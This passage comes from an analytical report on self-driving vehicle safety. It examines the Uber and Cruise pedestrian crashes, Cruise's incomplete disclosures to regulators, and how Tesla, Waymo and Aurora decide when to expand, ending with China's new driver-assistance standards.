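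Uber's record on the route would have encouraged this. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, without killing anyone. By the rule of three, no deaths over that distance shows only that the death rate was less than about 500 times the human rate. A manager who did not know this could easily have mistaken the record for strong evidence of safety.

### How the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

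At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing Fifth Street in San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car had nobody aboard to take over. It began to brake a quarter of a second before it reached the woman and hit her at 18.6 miles an hour.

Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's dealings with regulators, while the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing and driverless passenger services in the state. Exponent found that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, and that the Cruise car may not have been able to avoid her.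 Cruise made a stronger claim when it announced the reports, writing that its car "unavoidably struck her".

Exponent's own figures give some reason to doubt that claim. They show the Cruise car would have stopped in time if it had begun braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to respond. A surprised human driver typically needs two to three seconds to react at night, but a computer should need much less. The software did not brake in that time because it did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her, and it did not predict that she would enter the Cruise car's lane.

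The car's behaviour after the impact is easier to judge. It stopped in less than two seconds, then almost immediately moved off again. Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over after a side collision. At the moment of impact, the woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the laser scanners could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over.

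Even then, the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. A mislabelled lane edge on its map led the software to treat the position as unsuitable for stopping. The car drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped only because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software registered as a fault. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

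Pulling over after a minor collision keeps a car from blocking traffic. As with Waymo's cars and the school buses, a rule meant to clear the road caused harm when the software misread the situation.

### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer posted on an internal channel that the car had moved while the woman was beneath it. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees had received this information before Cruise met the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later that morning. In each meeting Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". A poor internet connection probably kept officials in all three meetings from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. In a fourth meeting that afternoon, with the city's transport, police and fire departments, the video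 played normally and officials asked about it.

NHTSA received the full video within hours, but the DMV did not get a copy for ten days. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. The company showed journalists a shorter video that ended before its car hit the woman, and it kept using this version after senior staff knew that the car had dragged her. Fortune (2024) reported that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote-assistance staff saw at the time, although Quinn Emanuel found interview notes in which one of them recalled seeing and hearing "the bumps".

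The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement and that the DMV had learned of it from another agency. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to correct the software so that they would stay stopped after this kind of collision.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive anyone. It argued that a company trying to hide the dragging would probably not have given the video to NHTSA on the same day. The argument is fair, but the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. The firm also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging.

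Later events make that conclusion look generous. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. In November, in an agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. Cruise had also faced a possible fine from the state commission. Fortune (2024) reported that the fine could have reached $1.5 million and that Cruise had offered $75,000. The two sides eventually settled on $112,500.

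### Cruise's expansion and GM's withdrawal

Cruise was expanding quickly before the crash. It opened a driverless service in San Francisco in September 2021, began charging for rides in June 2022 and obtained permits for Phoenix that September. It was also pursuing a service in Austin and had explored Nashville, Japan and Dubai. In its annual report for 2022, GM said Cruise aimed to deliver its services "as soon as possible", but described safety as "the gating metric" for expansion.

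In August 2023 California's utilities commission gave both Cruise and Waymo permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet in the city. So when the October crash happened, Cruise was competing directly with Waymo and already in trouble with the DMV.

The Quinn Emanuel report connects Cruise's expansion with its conduct after the crash. Cruise wanted to expand in San Francisco when early news stories blamed its car and did not mention the Nissan. One executive wrote "we are under siege", and senior managers became preoccupied with correcting the story. This is evidence that commercial worries made Cruise less open, but not that a deadline caused the software fault. Both firms excluded Cruise's wider safety processes from their work.

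In November 2023 The New York Times reported that people at Cruise blamed a culture, led by its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, that put speed ahead of safety. If they were right, Cruise may have expanded before engineers had properly tested what the cars did after a collision. But this remains an inference, because no published investigation traces the misread collision or the mislabelled map to a decision to save time.

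Vogt resigned that month. Cruise then dismissed much of its senior leadership and cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it hired a chief safety officer and returned its cars to the road with human drivers aboard. GM had spent more than $10 billion on the robotaxi business since 2016. In December 2024 it stopped funding the business, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, and moved the work into driver assistance for its own cars.

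Cruise had been losing large sums before the crash, so the crash was probably not the only reason it lost the business. But the suspension stopped its paid service while Waymo continued to grow. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, a tiny amount compared with the loss of the business. If Cruise hurried to keep up with Waymo, it made a very expensive mistake.

### Would a slower schedule have prevented the failures?

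A later deadline helps only if someone uses the extra time to find and fix the fault. The table applies this test to the main failures in both cases.

| Failure | What could have prevented it | Would extra time have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's operator watched a television show | Regular checks of the camera recordings | No, because Uber already had the cameras |
| Uber turned off Volvo's emergency braking | Different radar frequencies and a rule for conflicting brake commands | Quite possibly |
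| Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions | Keeping the positions after a change of classification | Possibly |
| Cruise's software misread the collision | Tests with a person partly hidden from the sensors | Only if someone had thought of the tests |
| Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging | Telling regulators what the company knew | No, because the information was already available |

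The best argument for a slower schedule comes from Volvo's automatic braking. Uber had treated Volvo's system as incompatible with its self-driving system, but after the crash Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on how to choose between brake commands. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, the two systems could run together. If Uber had done this work before testing at 45 miles an hour, Herzberg would probably have survived. In the meantime, Uber could have kept testing at lower speeds or with a second operator to watch the road.

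Uber made many other changes before it resumed testing. The software now kept an object's earlier positions and allowed for people crossing anywhere, and it no longer delayed emergency braking. In a simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber ran that simulation itself, and its engineers already knew which failures to look for.

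The company also put two people in each car again, and installed cameras that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It set up a separate safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop. At first it tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 miles an hour. It expected to finish its new safety management system in about 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another developer. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

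Delay would have helped Cruise less unless the company had also changed how it tested. Cruise estimated at the time of the recall that, without the correction, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles in total, which gave them a 5% to 39% chance of such a collision, so ordinary driving was quite likely not to reveal the fault. The cars would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of one.

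Driving fewer miles would have reduced the chance of the crash happening by October 2023, but would have left the fault in the software. Engineers would have had a better chance of finding it by asking what the car would do if it hit someone its sensors could no longer see properly. They could have tested that in a simulator and with a dummy on a track. Cruise could also have avoided the harm with a simpler rule requiring a car that had hit a person to stay still until someone had checked. That rule would have left more cars blocking the road after minor collisions, and San Francisco officials were already criticising the company for blocking roads.

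### Explanations that don't depend on competition

A company with no competitors might have made several of the same mistakes. Using one operator per car saves wages even without competition, and an inexperienced safety manager may overlook a danger even with plenty of time. Luu, who published a detailed summary of the Quinn Emanuel report, attributes much of Cruise's conduct to a difference in culture. He argues that behaviour the lawyers found unconscionable is normal in technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most of them would have been. Consistent with this, Cruise's staff treated a meeting with a safety regulator as a chance to correct bad publicity.

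However, culture and competition are hard to separate. A company may recruit people who value speed because its investors want it to catch up with competitors, and it may delay hiring safety specialists because they would slow it down. The NTSB found that Uber had a poor safety culture, but this finding doesn't explain why Uber's managers allowed it.

Other companies faced similar competition and behaved differently, so competition can't be the whole explanation. Cruise was testing with two people in each car when Uber had only one, and Waymo was competing for the same San Francisco customers when Cruise lost its permit. Competition may have more effect on a company that is behind than on one that is ahead. Uber and Cruise were both trying to catch up with Waymo, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a weaker team can win by taking more risk than a stronger one. Two cases are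 too few to test this idea, especially as investigators studied these companies only because something had gone wrong. Nobody has published an equally detailed account of a developer that hurried and had no serious crash.

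## How do Tesla, Waymo and Aurora weigh speed against proof?

Nobody has published an investigation of Tesla, Waymo or Aurora as thorough as those of Uber and Cruise, but their launches, recalls and suspensions give some idea of how each company decides when to go ahead. Before its first driverless service, none of them had driven enough miles to prove from crash statistics that its vehicles were as safe as human drivers. Tesla could cite billions of miles driven under customers' supervision, Waymo could cite years of trials with safety drivers, and Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, could cite a completed safety case.

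### Tesla's customers as test drivers

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes on city streets and motorways while the customer watches. Tesla gave an early version to a small group of customers in October 2020 and had opened it to every North American buyer by the end of 2022. Tesla sends updates over the air, so one release can reach far more cars than Waymo and Aurora own combined.

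Early versions included a function that Tesla called a rolling stop. Unlike Waymo's school-bus fault, it was deliberate. At a junction where every driver has a stop sign, the car could drive through without stopping, at up to 5.6 miles an hour, if the speed limits were low and the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many human drivers do the same, but it is illegal. After meeting NHTSA officials, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022 and switched the function off with an update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

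In October 2025 NHTSA opened a wider inquiry into whether Full Self-Driving breaks traffic law, including by running red lights and driving in the wrong lane. BGR reports that the inquiry was based on 58 incident reports. Tesla's customers had driven nearly 6 billion miles with the system by then, or about 100 million miles per report. The reports justify investigating, but the true rate of violations is almost certainly far higher than they suggest, because a driver who stops the car from running a red light seldom writes to the regulator.

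Tesla argues that a very large supervised fleet finds rare cases faster. Its customers passed 10 billion miles in 2026. Even if they reached that total as late as November, they had been driving at least 850 million miles a quarter, 17 times as far as Waymo's fleet. At that rate, they would meet a once-in-100-million-mile situation eight or nine times a quarter, compared with about once every two quarters for Waymo's cars. Tesla's customers also drive in snow and in small towns, where Waymo has little or no service.

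But Tesla learns from a rare case only if the car records it and someone recognises its importance. A careful driver may take over before the software makes a mistake, so Tesla can't be sure what the car would have done. Customers can also switch the system off where they distrust it, such as at roadworks, which may be where Tesla most needs data.

The main objection to Tesla's approach is that the test puts customers at risk, along with pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to take part. Waymo paid trained employees to watch its early cars. Tesla's customers pay for the software, watch it themselves and remain responsible for its mistakes. But if a person supervising the software crashes less often than the same person driving alone, Tesla is making its customers safer while it collects its data.

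Tesla claims that its supervised system has about nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter highly critical of the company. Motorhead notes that 58% of the miles in Tesla's October 2026 safety report were on motorways, where human drivers also crash less often per mile. Motorhead also counts 950 crashes involving Tesla driver assistance in which an airbag deployed from January to September 2026, compared with about 350 a year earlier. For the crash rate to stay the same, the miles driven would have had to grow 2.7 times, and Motorhead argues that they grew more slowly. However, the crash count seems to include Tesla's older Autopilot system, so dividing it by Full Self-Driving miles would be misleading.

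Fatal crashes are no easier to interpret. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three found in federal records that Tesla had partly redacted. A report that the system was engaged doesn't establish that it caused the crash, and without the crash description, outsiders can't judge whether it did.

The stakes are high because the fleet is so large. At the 2025 national rate, about 44 people would die over 4 billion miles of human driving. If supervised software raised or lowered that rate by 10%, about four more or four fewer people would die over the same distance.

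### Taking the monitors out of the robotaxis

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, initially for invited riders, using Model Y cars with an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene. Within weeks, NHTSA contacted the company about videos of the cars braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Tesla started running some cars without the employee in January 2026.

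On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA opened an audit of the vehicle's certification the same day. The service was open to the public, but only in limited parts of Austin (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026) reported that 45 Cybercabs were registered in Texas.

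In a little over 14 months, Tesla went from supervised rides for invited guests to a car that no passenger could drive. Waymo took about three years from first removing the safety driver to opening a driverless service to the public. A later entrant can reasonably move faster, since perception software and computers have improved a great deal since 2017. But Tesla had only about half a million robotaxi miles two months before it began removing monitors, while Waymo had about 4 million test miles when it first removed the safety driver. If Tesla had good evidence that its cars were ready, most of it must have come from the customer fleet or simulation, and Tesla has not published it in a form that outsiders can check.

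Tesla's robotaxi service is still too small to do much harm. Electrek's figure of 380,000 unsupervised miles by July 2026 works out to about 0.04 expected deaths, even if the cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers. Making the supervised fleet 10% safer or more dangerous would prevent or cause roughly a hundred times as many. For now, Tesla's decisions about its customers' software matter much more for safety than its decisions about robotaxis, although the robotaxis attract more attention.

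NHTSA is also considering a petition, submitted on 23 September 2026, that alleges Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*. The agency opened a file on 9 October and has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open an investigation. Tesla does not disclose how many robotaxis it operates, but NHTSA estimates that the petition covers about 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs.

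The evidence so far is three videos, one complaint to the agency and three social media reports, none involving a crash or injury. Videos can show that a car was speeding but not why. Tesla may have set the cars to keep up with traffic, or the software may have missed the signs. The rolling stop makes the first explanation conceivable, but it isn't evidence that Tesla set the cars to speed.

### Nine crashes in half a million miles

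Tesla reported nine robotaxi crashes to NHTSA between July and November 2025. The fleet had driven about 500,000 miles by then, or about 55,000 miles per crash. DonanımHaber's *Tesla'nın robotaksileri insan sürücülerden daha fazla kaza yapıyor olabilir* attributes the mileage figure to a chart in Tesla's financial report. Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* gives the rate for human drivers as one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles and calls the difference nearly tenfold.

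That comparison is unfair to Tesla for two reasons. The human figure counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles, so it is too low by a factor of about 1.8. Tesla also has to report minor contacts that few people would mention to the police. The nine crashes include hitting an animal and hitting a fixed object in a car park.

Waymo's crash reports allow a fairer comparison. Teoh and colleagues judged that about 17% of the crashes in federal reports on its driverless cars would normally be reported to the police. The next table applies the same share to Tesla.

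| Crashes per million miles | Tesla robotaxis, with monitors | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers in Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal reports | 18 | 7.4 | No equivalent |
| Police-reportable | About 3 | 1.3 | 3.5 |

On this estimate, Tesla's cars crashed about as often as human drivers and more than twice as often as Waymo's. The estimate is rough because nine crashes are consistent with a rate of 8 to 34 reports per million miles, and the lower figure is close to Waymo's. NHTSA raised its damage threshold for reporting in June 2025, so Tesla may have had fewer trivial incidents to report. Tesla's cars also had monitors aboard who should have prevented some crashes, so the software may crash more often without them.

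The count also includes crashes that people caused. Until May 2026, Tesla had asked NHTSA to withhold the company's descriptions of crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that the newly released text describes two crashes in which a remote worker was driving. In one, the car drove up a kerb into a metal fence, and in the other, it hit a construction barricade at about nine miles an hour. At most competitors, remote staff advise the software but don't steer, so those companies' cars still count as Level 4.

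By January 2026 the total had reached 14 crashes, two of them with minor injuries. In November, Loynds (2026) reported in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab had crashed eight times in the two months after launch. According to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*, only four of the eight crashes happened in the driverless service. All four were scrapes at under five miles an hour, and nobody was hurt. The other four involved test cars with a steering wheel and a driver. One of these was a collision at 53 miles an hour on a motorway in Philadelphia.

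Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate from the four driverless crashes because Tesla has published no mileage for the Cybercab. If 45 cars each drove 140 miles a day, about as far as a Waymo car, for two months, they had one crash every 95,000 miles. If they drove 20 miles a day, they had one every 13,500 miles, a rate seven times as high. Without the mileage, outsiders also can't tell whether a later release makes the cars safer, since a rise in crashes could mean only that Tesla is running more cars.

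Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, but its crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' analysis of federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Someone who saw only the count might conclude that the cars were getting worse.

Tesla's robotaxi record is also a modest test of its argument about fleet size. Under the Duane model with an α of 0.5, a developer with 10 billion miles would have a failure rate about six times lower than one with 271 million, if both started with the same rate. Nothing in the crash reports suggests that Tesla has such an advantage. The extra miles have not been enough to put Tesla ahead, though they may still have helped, since the two companies use different sensors and started with different failure rates.

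### Waymo's path to the motorway

Waymo's expansion onto motorways began cautiously. Its cars first drove on them with a safety driver, then from 2024 carried employees in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, and only then took paying customers, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. When California allowed Waymo to expand in March 2024, the company promised to do so in a "careful and incremental" way and said it had no immediate plans for motorway service there, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. It did not offer motorway rides to the public in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix until November 2025.

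An early sign that road closures could cause trouble came in April 2024, when a Waymo car pulled into a coned-off area beside a motorway ramp in San Francisco, and five more Waymos and several human drivers followed it. The car's only other route was the motorway, which Waymo did not yet let its driverless cars use in the Bay Area, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

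Two years later, Waymo's cars began driving into motorway roadworks. The dates up to June in the next table come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee starts reviewing the incidents, and restricts motorway driving until staff have better information about closures |
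| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | The committee restricts motorway driving again |
| 8 June | The Safety Board decides on a recall, covering 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo begins installing new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins returning to motorways |
| 1 October to 9 November | Cars enter closed motorway lanes in 11 more incidents |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its motorways |
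| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, with no remedy ready |

Waymo attributed the entries to software that failed to recognise roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, as with the school buses, one sensible rule overrode another. Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, posted that his car had accelerated among construction trucks while police chased it, according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026). Waymo says the later entries caused no collisions or injuries, but construction workers on foot have little protection from a car at motorway speed.

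Once several cars had failed, the committee restricted service the day after the May incidents, without waiting for a regulator. This is good evidence that Waymo will give up a valuable feature for safety. Its decisions to resume service are harder to defend. More incidents followed in May despite the April measures, and in the autumn despite the June software. Waymo began returning to motorways nine days after it started installing the new software and four days before every car had it, though it may have used only updated cars there.

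Nine days of ordinary driving could not have shown that the software worked. Waymo says its cars pass through roadworks more than 10,000 times a day. The 13 entries in April and May happened over 38 days, or about one in every 29,000 passes. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 90,000 passes without an entry to show that the new software was no worse. Its fleet makes that many in nine days, but mostly on ordinary streets, and those passes are weak evidence of how the cars handle motorways. The failures also came in groups, so thousands of successful passes through easy sites would not show that the cars could handle one confusing layout. Waymo must therefore have relied largely on simulation and tests with drivers.

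AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports 11 autumn incidents, which took place over 40 days. Incidents were therefore about as frequent as in the spring. The software may still have helped if Waymo was driving many more motorway miles by then. Waymo is open about its city driving but publishes no figures for motorway driving, the feature that has caused it the most trouble this year.

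California's ban followed two incidents in particular. On 5 November three cars entered roadworks near Burlingame, and on 6 November another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Three of the 11 entries took place on 9 November, before the ban. After the ban, Waymo also halted motorway service in other states. It told CBS News that it would continue testing on motorways with specialists behind the wheel, a return to the first of its original steps (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

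### Floods, police officers and a child in Santa Monica

Waymo's move into southern cities exposed another fault. On 20 April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio detected a flooded road and slowed down but still drove in, and the water swept it away. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps across the fleet that day. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles. But in May a car entered floodwater in Atlanta, and Waymo suspended service there and in San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. Waymo had gotten much less practice with flash floods in Phoenix and San Francisco. It could have stayed out of flood-prone cities until it had solved the problem, but it might not have discovered the problem without driving there.

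A crash on 8 May exposed a different weakness. A police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved forward and crashed. Uber's software had similarly discarded information it still needed. Waymo began updating its software in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash.

Waymo's software may have performed well in the collision that worried the public most. In January 2026 a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under six before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Using a model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. If so, the impact had more than 80% less energy than it would have had with that driver.

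The comparison is reasonable but incomplete. Waymo's model assumes the human driver was travelling at the same speed as the car, so it doesn't test whether a human would have approached more slowly. A cautious driver who saw children and double-parked cars near a school might already have been going at ten miles an hour, and might have stopped in time. Federal investigators are examining the collision. Whether 17 miles an hour was too fast for that street matters at least as much as how quickly the car braked.

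### Did Waymo speed up because of its rivals?

Waymo's expansion has sped up. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and offered driverless rides in five cities by November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. A year later it had 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). It added a city about every 15 months for the first five years, then an operating area about every six weeks.

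The change came soon after Tesla launched in Austin and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, began public rides in Las Vegas. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (May 2026) described Waymo as increasing its pace while both rivals tried to catch up. Waymo was then providing 500,000 rides a week and still aimed to reach a million by the end of the year, even as floods and roadworks forced it to suspend service.

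The timing alone doesn't show that Waymo was responding to its rivals. It announced its plans for Miami in December 2024, the same month GM stopped funding Cruise and six months before Tesla carried its first robotaxi passenger. Its crash record was also improving as its mileage grew, and a company with good evidence that its cars are safe should expand faster. A growing market, cheaper vehicles and impatient investors could each have sped up its expansion too.

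Competition may still have influenced Waymo's decision to resume motorway driving so soon after the June update, though this is an inference. A company with no rivals could have kept its cars off motorways for the rest of 2026 with little harm to its business. Waymo needed motorways to serve airports and to make longer trips quick enough to attract customers, and Tesla was promising to launch in many of the same cities. Waymo describes the November recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology as it moves into more complex driving, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

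### Aurora and the observer in the cab

Aurora made its first driverless launch depend on finishing a safety case. It had planned to start by the end of 2024 but moved the date to April 2025 to finish the case. Its trucks then began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in daylight. Later releases added night driving and a route west to El Paso, and then more of the southern states, according to Jacobs in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*.

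At first an observer sat in the back of the cab. Within weeks the truck maker PACCAR asked Aurora to put the observer in the driver's seat because the trucks still contained prototype parts, according to ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix*. According to Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, Aurora agreed but said that the request had nothing to do with safety or technical problems and that the observer did not interact with the truck while it was driving itself. If that is right, the move made little difference to the risk, though an observer in the driver's seat can reach the brake, and PACCAR evidently wanted that option.

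PACCAR supplies trucks to Aurora and would share the blame for a crash, but it isn't under pressure from Aurora's share price, so it can slow a launch when Aurora's own managers are pressed to go ahead. In July 2026, Aurora launched a second fleet without observers, using trucks made by International. PACCAR and Volvo had still not fully approved operation without an observer, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*. Aurora could therefore remove the observer without waiting for PACCAR, although it first completed a new safety case for the International truck.

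Aurora's mileage could not have justified the decision by itself. Its trucks had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June. Even if they had no crashes of any kind, that would show only that they crash less than once every 147,000 miles, while American drivers have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles. Nearly all the evidence that the trucks are safe has to come from the safety case. Edge Case, a safety consultancy, reviewed it and found it well-structured, which is useful but doesn't test how the trucks drive.

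Aurora hopes to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, and each can cover the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix in about 15 hours. If every truck drove that far each day, the fleet would take just over two days to match all the driverless miles Aurora has recorded so far. Under the bootstrapping argument, those earlier miles would offer much reassurance about each increase in the fleet only if Aurora added trucks slowly.

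### The release decisions side by side

The table separates Tesla's two products because the company makes very different decisions about them.

| | Tesla customers' cars | Tesla robotaxis | Waymo | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises | The customer | An employee aboard at first, then nobody in some cars | Nobody aboard; remote staff advise | Nobody drives; PACCAR's trucks carry an observer |
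| What the company publishes | Its own safety report, with disputed methods | Crash reports, with little mileage | Driverless miles by city, crash data and approval criteria, but not its targets | Total driverless miles and an outline of its safety case |
| How a release spreads | Over the air to customers | A few cars in part of a city, then more | From safety drivers to employees to the public, then city by city | Route by route, with a safety case for each extension |
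| What stopped or delayed one | The 2022 recall of the rolling stop | Tesla has missed its own forecasts, without a full explanation | Roadworks, floods and California's motorway ban | An unfinished safety case, then PACCAR's request |

Waymo publishes the most evidence, and it also has the longest list of recalls and suspensions in 2026. Its fleet is much larger than Aurora's or Tesla's driverless fleet, so it encounters more rare situations and more people film its mistakes. A worse fault in a fleet of 45 driverless cars could go unnoticed for years. Tesla's and Aurora's shorter lists are therefore weak evidence that their driverless vehicles behave better.

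### What the companies say about competition

In December 2025 Musk wrote on X that Waymo had never really had a chance against Tesla. Earlier that year he had told investors that Tesla's robotaxis would reach half the American population by the end of 2025, and the company later listed seven new cities for the first half of 2026. By September its robotaxis were operating only in parts of Texas and Florida, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*.

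Such forecasts put pressure on engineers, since investors notice each missed date. But Tesla's missed dates suggest that something inside the company held the launches back. Tesla may have delayed for safety, or the cars may have worked too poorly to attract customers. A Reuters reporter in Dallas spent nearly two hours on a trip that should have taken 20 minutes. Karpathy's account of slow, steady progress at Tesla fits either explanation.

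Aurora provides the most direct evidence of pressure from investors. It lost $816 million in 2025 on revenue of $3 million. Ravi Shanker, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, wrote that investors and customers kept naming the same benchmark, a truck cab with no observer in it. He called this "the final significant milestone to proving that the technology is ready for commercialization". Aurora said the observer played no part in the driving, so removing one was not evidence that the software had improved. But Aurora had a strong financial reason to give investors this visible sign of progress, whether or not it made the trucks more reliable.

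## Can regulation make reliability work pay?

Investors pressed Aurora to take the observer out of the cab because it was a change they could see. In early 2025 Chinese carmakers came under similar pressure to offer driver assistance in cheap cars, and their government responded with limits on advertising and software updates. American regulators mostly act once a vehicle is on the road, while Britain, the European Union and the United Nations have chosen to require approval before use. Requiring approval should do the most to make a hasty release unprofitable, but only if the regulator can tell when a release isn't ready.

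### China's race to fit driver assistance

On 10 February 2025 BYD, China's largest carmaker, announced that it would fit a driver-assistance system called God's Eye across its range at no extra charge. The first 21 models included the Seagull, a small car that sold for under $10,000. The basic version could follow a route on motorways while the driver watched, and more expensive versions could also drive in cities. Two weeks later Tesla began offering city driving to Chinese customers, a launch it had planned before BYD's announcement. By late March Geely and Chery had promised to fit their own systems across most of their ranges. BYD had made it much harder for a rival to charge extra for driver assistance or leave it out.

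On the night of 29 March, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a motorway in Anhui province, and three students died. Roadworks had closed the car's lane. According to Xiaomi's published data, the driver-assistance system was on and the car was travelling at 72 miles an hour. The system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier two to four seconds after the warning, at about 60 miles an hour. At 72 miles an hour, a car covers 210 to 420 feet in that time. A driver who took a second and a half to react and then braked fully would have needed about 370 feet to stop, so the warning may have come too late even for an alert driver.

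China's industry ministry had begun to tighten its rules before the crash, telling carmakers in February to file software updates with the authorities before sending them out. On 16 April it met nearly 60 companies. Reuters, which saw a transcript, reported that the ministry told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements. It also reported that the ministry told them to release updates less often and to stop testing and improving driver assistance through remote updates to customers' cars without approval.

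The ministry has since drawn up two mandatory standards. The first covers driver assistance and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). It has separate requirements for systems that keep to one lane, those that can change lanes and those that follow a navigation route. Carmakers will have to record driving data and train users. 王 (2026) explains in *组合驾驶辅助系统安全国家标准发布* that assessors will use track tests, road tests and document checks.

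The second standard covers Levels 3 and 4 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that a system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. The authorities will assess the maker's capabilities, review its safety case and run their own confirmatory tests. A 2024 draft was only a recommendation. The ministry approved its first two Level 3 cars in December 2025 but restricted them to specified roads and limited one to about 31 miles an hour and the other to about 50.

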